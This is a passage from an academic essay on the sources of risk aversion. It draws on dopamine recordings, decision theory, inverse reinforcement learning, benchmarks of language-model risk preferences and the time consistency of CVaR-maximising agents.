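Louie's normalisation model is harder to rule out. Its neurons have equal learning rates but respond to reward along an S-shaped curve, and each neuron's curve can bend at a different reward size, σ. If two such neurons learn about the 11/0 gamble, the formula given earlier, with n at 2, implies that one with σ at 5 reverses at 4.2 and one with σ at 20 reverses at 7.2. The second neuron also responds about twice as steeply above its reversal point as below it, while the first responds less steeply above its reversal point than below it. The two neurons therefore pass both tests in the table without any bias in learning. Louie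 presents the model as a way for a brain to learn distributions, so it is a rival explanation of how neurons become optimistic or pessimistic, but it doesn't challenge the claim that they carry a distribution.

Changing the size of the rewards could separate the two explanations. If the prize falls from 11 to 2, a neuron with σ at 5 reverses at 1.4, which is above the average of 1, so it switches from pessimistic to optimistic. A neuron with fixed, unequal learning rates would stay pessimistic and reverse at about 0.8. Dabney and colleagues predict that neurons keep their order from most to least optimistic when the rewards change, but they did not test this. The test would be inconclusive if σ adapted to the size of the rewards.

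Another way is to vary only the chance of a reward. When every prize is the same size, a curve over reward size gives them all the same value, so the prediction for a 50% chance falls midway between those for 10% and 90%. Yet neurons still differed in Dabney's three-odour task and the first monkey experiment, where the prize was fixed. This counts against a curve over reward size as the whole explanation, unless the neurons' responses to the cues are themselves curved.

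### From a distribution to a choice

A brain can encode a distribution without using it, and it can use the distribution without preferring one spread to another.

A simulation by Dabney and colleagues shows how learning a distribution of rewards can help an agent that makes no choices. Neural networks saw pictures of dogs and birds and predicted the reward that followed. Birds always brought 1, while dogs brought −1 or 3 with equal probability, so the average reward was 1 for both. When dogs later brought 3 every time, a network that had learned distributions adjusted much faster than one that had learned averages, because it had already learned to tell dogs from birds by the different spreads of their rewards. Its advantage shrank greatly when new kinds of picture replaced the animals.

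Something similar may happen in mice. Lowet and colleagues identified odours from neural activity less accurately on the side of the brain that had lost dopamine inputs, mainly because they confused odours that predicted a fixed reward with odours that predicted a variable one. The distribution may help a mouse tell odours apart even if the mouse does not care about risk.

These mice showed no sign of caring whether a reward was certain or variable. They licked equally before both kinds of reward, and their faces, pupils and running did not reliably differ between the two. They may still have had a preference, because they never had to choose between the odours. The experiment found evidence of encoding but not of preference.

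A balanced group of optimistic and pessimistic neurons would not make an animal cautious. Suppose the animal must choose between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. In the example with three neurons, the predictions for the gamble are 3.67, 5.5 and 7.33. They average 5.5, so an animal that chose by this average would gamble. Each neuron's prediction is 11 times its share of learning from good surprises. If the average slope score of 0.48 in Dabney's mice reflects how their neurons learn, the average prediction would be 5.28, and the animal would still gamble.

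An animal could become cautious because of how it uses its predictions or because of the predictions themselves. In the first case, it could give the pessimistic neuron three times as much weight as each of the others, and would then value the gamble at 4.77. In the second, it could have no optimistic neuron, and the remaining two would average 4.58. It would take the 5 over the gamble in both cases.

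### Risky choices in people and monkeys

Experiments on choice give more direct evidence about preference. In 2012, Yael Niv and colleagues scanned people's brains while they learned by trial and error what different cues paid. One cue always paid 20 cents, and another paid 40 cents or nothing with even odds. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, closely resembled a prediction error. The researchers used this activity to infer the value people had learned to attach to each cue, and found that it depended on risk as well as on the average payment. The value of the risky cue also rose and fell with people's willingness to choose it. Niv and colleagues concluded that sensitivity to risk is built into human learning.

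The rise and fall is weaker evidence than it may seem, because even a learner with equal learning rates values a risky cue less after a loss and is then less likely to choose it. The dependence on risk is stronger evidence for unequal learning rates, but it could also have another cause. A learner that treated 40 cents as less than twice as good as 20 would also give the risky cue a lower value. Louie's simulations showed that one can easily mistake this kind of curved response for a bias in learning.

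William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz (2014) found signs of such a curve in two monkeys. They derived each monkey's utility for fruit juice from its choices between gambles and guaranteed amounts. The monkeys sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were larger, so their utility curves were S-shaped. The curves also predicted how the monkeys valued new gambles. The researchers then recorded dopamine neurons and found that responses to juice followed the slope of the utility curve, so an extra drop caused a larger response where the curve was steep than where it was flat.

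The neurons responded in the same way to juice that came unexpectedly, outside the choice task. These responses could therefore provide the gamble-free measure of desire that critics of the orthodox view need. In this experiment, the measure favours the orthodox view. If the monkeys had also given the better outcome less weight than its probability, as Buchak's cautious agents do, their choices should have implied a flatter curve at the top than their neurons did. The two curves were similar, but an experiment with two monkeys and one kind of reward can't show that they match exactly, and a small tendency to underweight the better outcome might have gone unnoticed.

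Ryo Sasaki and colleagues (2024) used light to activate the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to a region of the frontal cortex in macaques choosing between high-risk, high-return options and low-risk, low-return ones. Activating the branch to the lower part of the region made the monkeys choose the high-risk options more often, and activating the branch to the upper part had the opposite effect. Temporarily shutting down the region weakened the influence of risk on their choices.

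This is causal evidence that a dopamine pathway helps set how much risk a monkey takes, but it does not show which attitude the pathway changes. The high-risk options also offered larger prizes, so activating the pathway might have increased the monkeys' desire for large rewards, their liking for long odds or the weight they gave to the best outcomes. It could also have taught them to repeat whatever they had just chosen. A shift in preference on the first choice under stimulation, before any new outcome, would rule out this last explanation.

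Hunger is a more natural test of the same kind. Dabney and colleagues note that people and animals take different risks when they are hungry. Their example is a rat that needs a certain amount of cheese to avoid starving. If only the largest prize would save the rat, it should accept even very long odds. A rat that has learned the whole distribution can switch to the gamble at once, while one with a single biased estimate would first need new experience to change that estimate.

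### If desires are states of the reward system

These experiments would bear even more directly on an agent's ends if wanting something is a state of the brain's reward system. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder defended this view in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their theory, someone wants their team to win, for its own sake, if their brain treats the team's winning as a reward. This means that perceiving or thinking that the team has won helps produce the signal that drives reward learning. Desires usually also cause action and pleasure, but on this theory desire does not consist in these effects.

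The theory gives a fairly clear criterion for whether caution is a final end. A person wants safety for its own sake if their brain treats safety itself as a reward, in addition to the outcomes it leads to. A dopamine response to a safe option would not be enough to show this, because dopamine neurons also respond to cues that predict money or food, and the response may reflect only what the option leads to.

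The same drop of water can register as better than predicted in one dopamine neuron and worse than predicted in another. In the distributional model, this happens because the reward is the same for all the neurons but their predictions differ. A defender of the theory can say that the reward determines what the mouse wants, while the predictions concern how much of it the mouse will get. On this reading, most of the differences between neurons in these recordings don't reflect different desires.

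A more serious objection is that people could apparently have desires without reward learning. In one imagined case, a woman loses the capacity for reward learning through a brain injury but still hopes that her children will be happy, makes sacrifices for them and is miserable when they suffer. She still seems to want them to be happy. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that she no longer does, at least if the injury has destroyed the states that made her children's happiness count as a reward. A defender can answer that science often revises what people would say about imaginary cases, as chemistry did for water. That answer works if reward learning explains the actions and feelings that people associate with desire. In the imagined case those actions and feelings continue without it, so the defender has to argue that such a case could not really occur.

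De Font-Reaulx's account of reward suggests a different objection. If reward signals are only evidence about what is valuable, an injury that made a brain treat safety as a reward would give the brain misleading evidence rather than a new final end.

### What each view can claim

The orthodox view gets the most support from Stauffer's experiments with monkeys. The monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to juice along much the same curve that explained their gambles, even when they were not gambling. Defenders who think utility measures a real strength of desire need this kind of evidence. For those who define utility by choices, the neural data add nothing, because the choices already fixed the curve. The monkeys also sought risk when the amounts were small, which favours a different curve from the one economists usually draw for money.

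People who think we desire particular chances can point out that the striatum distinguishes certain from variable rewards in a general way, and that a brain that represents spread could attach value to it. But Lowet's mice showed no such preference, and none of these experiments shows that a brain counts a chance as a reward in itself. To test this, researchers could give an animal the same drop of juice after a gamble and after a cue that guarantees it, and correct for the animal's different predictions. If the animal dislikes chance for its own sake, the drop should count for less when it comes from the gamble.

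Someone who sees caution as a way of pursuing ends can argue that animals appear to have the information it requires. Their brains represent the better and worse possible outcomes as well as the average, so they could change how much weight each outcome gets without changing what they want or predict. Sasaki's results fit this view, because a short burst of activity in one pathway made monkeys bolder while the options stayed the same, though the fit would be better if the experiment had held the size of the prizes fixed. Lowet and colleagues say that many questions remain about how the brain turns a distribution into a single choice, which is the step where caution would operate on this view.

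The view that caution comes from how value is estimated has the best evidence for its mechanism. Neurons in the monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex seem to learn at different rates from good and bad surprises, and Niv's participants learned values that depended on risk. However, the recordings show optimistic and pessimistic neurons side by side, and a balanced mixture would not make an animal cautious overall. If the view is right, the mixture should lean towards pessimism in cautious animals. Lowet and colleagues mention research in which people with depression learned more from losses than from gains, which is the kind of imbalance the view predicts. But neither they nor Dabney's or Muller's team compared cautious animals with bold ones, so these recordings don't show whether a mouse that avoids gambles has more pessimistic neurons than one that seeks them.

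## Whether choices can reveal which view is true of an agent

Recordings of neurons have not settled which view is right, so most evidence about an agent's attitude to risk still comes from its choices. A single choice is weak evidence, because all four views can explain why an agent takes the sure 5 over the 11/0 gamble. The table gives one such agent for each view. Its last column shows each agent's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it finds exactly as good as the gamble.

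| Agent | Source of its caution | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility | Each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before | 2.75 |
| Dislike of luck | Any option counts as 1.5 units worse if luck decides the return | 4 |
| Squared probabilities | The better outcome gets a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Unequal learning rates | Bad surprises move the estimate twice as far as good ones | 3.67 |

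An observer can't identify the mechanism from the numbers alone, since a different curve or a stronger dislike of luck could produce any of them. The observer has to change the choice the agents face and see which ones switch.

### Six changes to the choice

| Change | Square-root utility | Dislike of luck | Squared probabilities | Unequal learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
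| Multiply every amount by 10 | Safe | Gamble | Safe | Safe |
| Add 20 to every outcome | Gamble | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Give both options a 90% chance of paying 11 anyway | Safe | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| State the odds instead of letting the agent learn them | Safe | Safe | Safe | Gamble |
| Let the agent see 1,000 more plays | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Offer 100 plays as a package, against a sure 500 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |

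Multiplying the stakes by ten raises the gamble's advantage in average return from 0.5 to 5, which outweighs a fixed dislike of luck worth 1.5. For the other three agents, everything scales in proportion, so they stay with the safe option, as would an agent whose dislike of luck grew with the stakes. Some utility curves produce the opposite change, such as an exponential agent with α at 0.02 that takes the original gamble but prefers a sure 50 to an even chance of 110. An agent whose choice changes with the stakes therefore doesn't have a fixed risk function or fixed learning rates and a plain desire for return, but all four views remain possible if its choice stays the same.

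Adding 20 to every outcome makes the square-root agent switch to the gamble, because it is less cautious when it has more. The other three agents and an exponential agent still choose the safe option, so the test is informative only if the agent switches. It also works only if the agent counts the 20 as part of the same return. An agent that treats the 20 as already its own may judge the rest as before.

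The 90% chance of 11 works like the shared tickets in the Allais choices. The agent's decision now matters only one time in ten, so the safe option has a 10% chance of paying 5 instead of 11, and the risky one has a 5% chance of paying nothing. An agent that maximises expected utility ignores what the options share, so it doesn't switch, whatever the shape of its utility curve. The agent that squares probabilities values the safe option at 9.86 and the risky one at 9.93, so it switches. The learner also switches if it experiences each option as a single draw, with estimates of 9.91 and 9.95. The agent that dislikes luck switches too, because both options now involve luck and the risky one has the higher average. A switch therefore counts against a curved desire for amounts but is consistent with the other three views.

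Telling the agents the odds distinguishes the learner from the other three, provided it can calculate an average from the odds. The learner then values the gamble at 5.5 and takes it, while the others already knew the odds, so their choices don't change. More plays don't distinguish any of these four agents, but they reveal caution that comes from early bad luck or too little data.

Repeating the gamble doesn't distinguish them either. All four accept the 100 plays if they judge the total as a single gamble and refuse if they judge each play separately, so their answer shows only how they group their choices.

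Together, the changes distinguish these four agents but not the four views. A desire about chances can take many forms, and an agent with one such desire would make the same choices as the squared-probability agent on every gamble with known odds. The two would differ only when the odds are unknown, as with the mystery coin, which the agent with the desire about chances prefers to the sure 5 and the squared-probability agent does not. Pettigrew's act-dependent utilities can reproduce every preference that Buchak's theory allows, so no choice could decide between his account and hers.

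### Inferring rewards and risk attitudes together

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and works back to the rewards that would explain it. An observer who also wants to know the agent's attitude to risk has two unknowns. Given the agent's policy, which is its probability of taking each action in each state, the observer looks for a reward function R and a rule ρ (rho) such that the policy maximises

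ρ(return under R)

Here ρ might be the plain average, a worst-case average or the average of a curved utility.

Even if the observer knows that ρ is the plain average, behaviour doesn't determine R. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result for agents that choose better actions more often but not always. However much behaviour one observes, one can replace R with

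R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (expected Φ of the next state)

for any function Φ (phi) of the state. Suppose Φ is 10 in one room and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. The new rewards charge the agent 9 for entering the room and pay it 10 when it leaves at the next step. The payment is worth 9 at the moment of entry, so the agent's choices don't change. Additional observations can help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that in one family of control problems, two suitably different agents with the same reward reveal it up to a constant.

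An unknown ρ adds a further ambiguity. Consider gambles that pay x with probability p and otherwise nothing. The square-root agent ranks them by p√x. The agent that squares probabilities ranks them by p²x, which is the square of p√x, so the two rankings are identical. Choices among such gambles therefore cannot show whether the agent's desire for return is curved or its treatment of probability is cautious. Adding 20 to every outcome makes the rankings differ. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, find something similar in sequential problems, where behaviour in one environment only partly identifies an agent's utility function and behaviour in several narrows it down.

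Most methods deal with the ambiguity by assuming a form for the attitude. Lazzati and Metelli represent it as a utility function, as the orthodox view does. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) infers a cost function together with a risk measure from a family that includes CVaR. Its method reproduced driving styles from highly cautious to risk-neutral and fitted people's behaviour better than a risk-neutral model. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) assumes a finite list of candidate attitudes that includes the true one. A better fit than a risk-neutral model's shows that the agent isn't neutral in the way that model assumed, but it is little evidence for a risk measure over a utility curve unless someone has fitted both.

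### What distributional inverse reinforcement learning recovers

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a whole distribution of rewards for each state and action, because the same action may bring a different reward each time. Their method works from a fixed set of recordings of an agent they call the expert. It assumes that the expert does at least as well as any imitator at every quantile of the return distribution, and not just on average. The program repeats three steps:

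1. It estimates the return distribution of its current imitation of the expert.
2. It adjusts the imitation to score better on a risk measure, with a bonus for varied behaviour. The usual measure is CVaR over the worst 5% of cases.
3. It adjusts the reward distributions so that the imitation no longer beats the expert at any quantile, while keeping them close to a prior guess.

In a test on a five-by-five grid, one goal gave a reliable reward and another gave a variable one. The method was given ten recordings of a cautious agent, which went to the reliable goal in nine of them. It located both goals and recovered the high variance of the variable goal's reward. An older method that matches only average returns missed the variance.

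That result depends on treating the expert as cautious. An agent that maximised its average return and found the second goal less rewarding could have produced the same ten recordings. Wu and colleagues' program attributes the expert's avoidance of that goal to variance partly because its own imitation of the expert avoids variance.

Wu and colleagues also applied the method to 159 sequences of behaviour from mice that explored an arena without any explicit reward. The inferred average rewards correlated at around 0.3 with dopamine levels recorded at the same time, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The method also matched the shape of the dopamine distributions better than the older method did. However, the researchers allowed for lopsided reward distributions because they already knew that dopamine signals are lopsided, so part of that match comes from the assumption.

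The simulated robots are a firmer test because the true rewards are known. In one task, a running robot faced a 10% chance of a large penalty whenever it went too fast. With ten recordings of a cautious expert, the method achieved an average return of 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for a program that copied the expert's actions directly.

Wu and colleagues repeated the same task with other risk measures. In this comparison, CVaR over the worst 5% of cases scored 3,540, and a measure based on a single low quantile scored almost the same, 3,539. CVaR over the worst 90% scored 2,851, and a strongly risk-seeking measure scored only 445. An observer could use such results to rule out that the expert was risk-seeking, but not to tell one cautious rule from another. Calculating the scores also requires the true rewards, which nobody has for a mouse. Wu and colleagues don't claim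 to recover a unique reward, and they leave learning the risk measure from behaviour to future work.

### The objective in training and the agent that results

An observer who knows an artificial agent's training objective still has to infer which view is true of the agent. The objective describes how the designer scored the agent, and the finished agent need not contain anything that corresponds to it.

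Suppose one designer trains a network to maximise its average return over the worst half of cases. Another reduces the prize from 11 to 9 and trains a network to maximise the plain average. Both networks learn to take the 5, and if all they do is output an action, they could be identical. Neither needs to store a return distribution or a level of caution. If the chance of winning rose to 99%, each might go on taking the 5 out of habit. On Butlin's account, an agent's learning history helps determine its goals, so the two might still have different ends, although the difference would not affect anything they did.

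A quantile agent that applies CVaR each time it chooses is another matter, because it does contain a separate setting for caution.

The chatbot experiments by Liu and colleagues include both kinds of system. They compare their own model, which takes the risk level as an input, with a collection of models that each have one fixed level. Another comparison system produces a new level of caution by blending the outputs of two fixed models trained at nearby levels. From outside, this system seems to have an adjustable level of caution, even though the level in each model it blends is fixed.

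Training can also change more than caution. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained language models on constitutions, which are written descriptions of a character. In one model, a constitution that favoured caution raised the score on a test of risk aversion from 0.53 to 0.95 and the score for myopia from 0.33 to 0.70. Risk-seeking training lowered both scores. The training therefore seems unlikely to have changed a single setting that controlled only risk.

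### What looking inside could add

If researchers can find and alter the part of an agent that makes it cautious, they can check what else changes. If its predictions change, the caution came from its estimates. If it now values sure amounts differently relative to one another, the caution came from how much it wants each amount. If neither changes and only its choices between gambles do, the agent either has something like Buchak's risk function or cares about chances. Researchers could tell these apart by comparing its responses to an 11 won by luck and a guaranteed 11, as with the drops of juice.

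*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) uses models' answers about gambles to find patterns of internal activity that can steer their risk preferences. Risk is hard to isolate, however. The paper's word lists for contrasting risk with safety put "loss" and "danger" on one side and "gain" and "protection" on the other, so a pattern found from these lists alone might represent bad outcomes as much as uncertain ones. Even a pattern that isolated risk would need the checks on predictions and on sure amounts before it could favour one view.

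### Risk preferences in language models

Language models can read stated odds and answer thousands of questions, so researchers can run many of these tests on them. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, and asked each question 50 times. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a risk-neutral model has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. They then reworded the question in 37 ways that kept the same information and in 31 ways that added a detail that shouldn't matter.

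GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their answers. The largest shift for any of them was under 0.2 tokens, when GPT-5.6 Sol had to answer in a different format. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent varied by about 0.9 tokens even across the most similar four-fifths of the rewordings, and by about 1.5 depending on whether it saw the offers together or separately. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable, but its figures measure spread, so they mean the opposite.)

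Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models choose consistently under rewording because they calculate the expected value and choose by it, which gives the same answer however the question is phrased. This consistency may therefore not reflect a real preference, as it normally would suggest. Their results also suggest that the models don't choose this way in every case. They offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times an average amount, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the average at $10 million. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at $10 and 15% at $10 million.

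This test of scaling the stakes counts against several simple explanations. An agent with a fixed risk function or a square-root utility would give up the same percentage at every level. With an exponential curve, an agent that gave up 5% at $10 would give up almost the whole possible 50% by $1,000. A curve that bends slightly more at each level would fit, but so would imitation of people, who also tend to become more cautious as stakes rise.

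Some models' attitudes to risk also depend on who benefits. For the 20-token gamble, Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.1 when it chose for itself, 8.0 for a human and 9.5 for another AI. These differences look more like an estimate of what each recipient would want, or a view about how much risk to take for others, than a single attitude of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent was 9.5 in all three cases.

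Opus 5 departed most from neutrality in realistic scenarios, and its explanations show why the label "risk averse" can mislead. In one scenario, it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or accept an even chance of 80 or 10. It chose the 14, although the gamble averaged 45, and wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. If that is true, the choice is not evidence of its attitude to risk, because the model doesn't want more of what the gamble offers. In a pension scenario, it argued that a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them, which describes a curved utility function. A model's explanation may not be the cause of its choice, but these two suggest different causes for what the benchmark records as the same attitude. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate attitudes to risk from the value of additional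 units.

Most models nearly always stated an expected value before turning down the option with the higher average, and that value was rarely wrong. Most of this caution therefore didn't come from a mistaken estimate of the average, as far as one can trust the written reasoning.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles, presented either as stated odds or as lists of past outcomes. Frontier models trained to reason step by step mostly chose like an agent that maximises average payoff, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. Conversational models had correlations below 0.5, and their choices depended on the order of the options, whether the question described gains or losses, and whether they had to explain themselves. They also departed much further from maximising average payoff when they saw past outcomes instead of odds.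 They may have estimated the odds badly, though not necessarily because of unequal learning rates, since they read each list at once and the outcomes in a short list can differ from the true odds.

This kind of instability makes it hard to attribute a preference about risk to conversational models. Wording can have an even larger effect outside lotteries. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem, and the share choosing one of the two options was 4.3% with one wording and 68.8% with the other.

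Ge and colleagues also ran into the inference problem. They fitted people's choices with two versions of a model with a curve for money and a weighting of probabilities. The curve parameter was 0.04 in the first version, which means extreme caution, and 0.87 in the second, close to the neutral value of 1. The two versions fitted about equally well and differed mainly in how they treated losses and randomness in choice. The first version alone would suggest that people are far more cautious than language models, while the second alone would suggest little difference between them.

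*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports what looks like widespread caution. When a gamble and a sure amount had the same average payoff, eight of the nine models tested took the gamble on only 11% to 38% of trials. But choosing the sure amount in these cases doesn't lower the average payoff, so even a very slight preference for safety could produce this result.

The best evidence for a lasting disposition comes from *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), which measured how readily six models turned their own judgement of a risk into a decision across three different tasks. The method compares decisions with each model's own beliefs, which reduces the chance of mistaking a difference in prediction for a difference in attitude. Five of the models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks, and Grok 4 was the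 exception. The result is suggestive, since the order covers only five models and Grok 4 was set aside after the fact. It supports the claim that some models are reliably more cautious than others, but it doesn't show whether a cautious model wants safety, wants the good outcomes less, or follows a cautious rule, because all three could produce the same order.

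## Whether an agent would keep its attitude to risk

The tests so far look at what an agent chooses, or how it works, at one time. Another kind of evidence is whether its caution lasts. People usually protect what they want for its own sake. Parents who love their children would refuse a pill that ended the love, even if it spared them a lot of worry. But people correct their mistakes when they notice them. So if an agent wants caution for its own sake, one might expect it to stay cautious as events unfold, and to preserve its caution if it could alter itself. If its caution is a mistake, one might expect the agent to remove it.

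### A plan the agent abandons

Suppose a fair coin decides what an agent will face. If it lands tails, the agent gets a return of −10. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between the sure 5 and the 11/0 gamble. The agent maximises CVaR over the worst 95% of cases, which is mildly cautious because it ignores only the best 5%.

Before the toss, the agent compares two plans by leaving out the best 5% of all cases and averaging the rest:

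- **Take the 5 after heads:** (0.5 × −10 + 0.45 × 5) / 0.95 = −2.89
- **Gamble after heads:** (0.5 × −10 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.20 × 11) / 0.95 = −2.95

The agent plans to take the sure 5. If the coin lands heads, the −10 is no longer possible, and the agent compares the options again. The sure 5 scores 5, but the gamble scores (0.5 × 0 + 0.45 × 11) / 0.95 = 5.21, so it takes the gamble instead.

The toss changes only the share of the heads cases that the agent ignores. The agent has learned nothing about the gamble, and its rewards and its rule are the same as before. Before the toss, the best 5% of all cases lie on the heads side, where they make up 10% of the cases. The agent therefore plans for heads using the worst 90% of those cases, and by that measure the gamble scores only 4.89. After heads, the agent ignores only the best 5% of the remaining cases. The fraction of heads cases it counts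 rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and the gamble becomes the better option at about 0.92.

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), a survey, defines a decision problem as time consistent if an agent that solves it again later, after some chance events, finds that its original plan is still the best. To keep to its plan, the agent in the example would have to lower its fraction to 0.90 when the coin lands heads. Agents that maximise a single quantile have the same difficulty. An agent that maximises the 0.75 quantile of the return before the toss has to maximise the median after heads. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, explain that the best policy for such an agent generally depends on a changing quantile level as well as on the state.

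### Judging risk afresh at every step

An agent can avoid the reversal by applying the risk measure separately at each step, working backwards. It first values the choice after heads at 5.21, the score of the gamble. It then treats this value as a sure amount when it evaluates the toss, which gives (0.5 × −10 + 0.45 × 5.21) / 0.95 = −2.80. Taking the 5 would still give −2.89, so the agent plans to gamble and does so.

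This agent is consistent but has a different objective. Over whole courses of events, the worst 95% of cases still average −2.95 if it gambles and −2.89 if it doesn't, so someone who wanted those cases to go as well as possible would not want this agent to act for them.

The change can also increase caution. Osogami (2012), in *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, describes a road on which the travel time is 10 in normal traffic. Traffic is busy with probability 0.1, and the travel time is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 80. The slowest half of all journeys averages 18. Averaging the slowest half within each kind of traffic, and then the worst half of those results, gives 21, which is higher than the average for any half of the journeys. According to the survey, step-by-step and whole-course objectives are equivalent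 without discounting, but Osogami's example involves no discounting, so the equivalence can't hold for CVaR.

No other choice of later measures would remove the gap, at least among the coherent risk measures, a standard class that includes CVaR. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, report that of the measures in this class that depend only on the return distribution, only the plain average and the worst case can be rebuilt from step-by-step measures of the same kind. Even an agent that uses the worst case can later reject a plan it first rated among the best. Before the toss, both plans have a worst case of −10, so planning to gamble is as good as planning to take the 5. After heads, the worst case is 0 for gambling and 5 for taking the 5, so the plan to gamble is no longer among the best.

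Shapiro and Li also show that consistency is easier to achieve than it sounds. They prove that, for a broad class of risk measures, if no other policy is uniformly better than a given one, that policy stays optimal under some choice of later measures. They construct these measures by judging later stages only on cases in which the policy does no worse than its rivals. Whether a policy is consistent therefore depends on how the agent judges the later stages, and the choice of later measure may be hard to justify except on the ground that it makes the policy consistent.

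### What common algorithms optimise

Many cautious distributional agents choose, in each state, the action whose remaining returns have the best CVaR. They neither apply the measure step by step in this way nor optimise it over the whole course. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* that this procedure is not guaranteed to find the policy with the best CVaR from the start. The same holds for other measures of this type, except the plain average and simple rescalings of it.

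Their example has two steps. At each, the agent can accept a sure −5 or take a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. The agent cares about the worst 10% of cases.

1. At the second step, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes are all −10, so the agent takes the −5.
2. At the first step, the agent knows that it will later take the −5. If it gambles now, its worst tenth of cases will end at −15. If it takes the −5 now as well, it will end at −10 for certain, so it does that.

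If it gambled twice, it would end with −20 in 1% of cases, 90 in 18% and 200 in 81%. The worst tenth of cases would average (0.01 × −20 + 0.09 × 90) / 0.1 = 79. The agent therefore accepts a certain loss of 10 when gambling twice would have scored 79 by its designer's own measure.

Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in an agent trained to cross a small grid. Some squares always gave a reward of 20, and others gave 100 three times in four and otherwise nothing. The standard agent learned to visit the reliable squares, and its total return was always negative. An agent whose policy also took its history into account usually finished with a high positive return. The experiment demonstrates the problem well but is limited evidence for the solution, because they tested only toy tasks and their theory assumes that chance affects only the rewards, not where an action leads.

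*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likewise concludes that such algorithms don't reliably find the best policy for a measure like CVaR, although they sometimes learn faster or achieve a higher average return. So an observer who knows that a designer chose CVaR can't assume that the finished agent maximises it.

### Keeping the original objective

An agent can optimise CVaR over the whole course if it remembers enough. It does this by calculating CVaR another way. For each possible threshold, it finds the average shortfall below the threshold across all cases, divides that by 0.95 and subtracts the result from the threshold. The highest value it gets is the CVaR.

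In the coin example, the best threshold for the plan of taking the 5 is 5. Tails comes up half the time and falls 15 short of this threshold, so the average shortfall is 7.5, which gives 5 − 7.5 / 0.95 = −2.89, as before. Suppose the agent keeps this threshold after heads. Winning 11 is then no better than receiving 5, because amounts above the threshold don't count, while losing the gamble means a shortfall of 5. The agent therefore takes the 5, as planned.

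Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, build agents that do this. Each agent's state includes a running total called the stock. In the example, the stock starts at −5, the negative of the threshold, and every reward adds to it. When the agent reaches the choice, its stock is still −5, and taking the 5 brings it to zero. With discounting, the agent also rescales the stock as time passes.

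Once the threshold is fixed, the agent is an expected utility maximiser whose utility curve is flat above 5. Its choices are consistent because the −10 after tails adds the same amount to both plans and so can't affect which one is better. This consistency depends on keeping the original threshold. If the agent compared the options' CVaRs again after heads, the new threshold would be 11, and it would change its mind and gamble. Moghimi and colleagues call their policies time consistent because they remain optimal under the objective set at the start, which amounts to a commitment.

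### Exponential utility and the effect of discounting

Any agent that maximises the expected utility of its total undiscounted return avoids the reversal if it remembers what it has already earned. An exponential agent doesn't need this memory, because past rewards don't affect its choices. According to *Dynamic risk measures* (2010), exponential utility is the only time-consistent rule among risk measures that depend only on the return distribution, never penalise diversification and are sensitive to every possible loss. The agent's α must also stay constant.

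This no longer holds with discounting. In another of Osogami's examples, a decision maker has to accept one of two bills. The first is for $1,000 in a year, payable with probability 0.3, and the second is for $2,000 in two years, payable with probability 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.92 a year and an α of 0.001, the first bill is as bad as a certain cost of $373 today and the second as bad as $367, so the decision maker prefers the second. Just before the first year ends, the figures are $415 and $425, so the decision maker now prefers the first, despite having learned nothing new. The preference reverses because both bills are closer, so discounting reduces them less, and an exponential agent is more cautious about larger amounts.

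*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* points out that the agent has to use a different utility at each step to keep its original ranking. In effect, it multiplies α by the discount factor γ each time. Suppose α starts at 0.1 and γ is 0.9. If the choice between the sure 5 and the gamble comes up within ten steps, the agent plans to take the 5. If the choice comes later, α will have fallen below 0.033, and the agent plans to gamble. An agent that reset α to 0.1 on reaching the choice would take the 5 even if it had planned to gamble.

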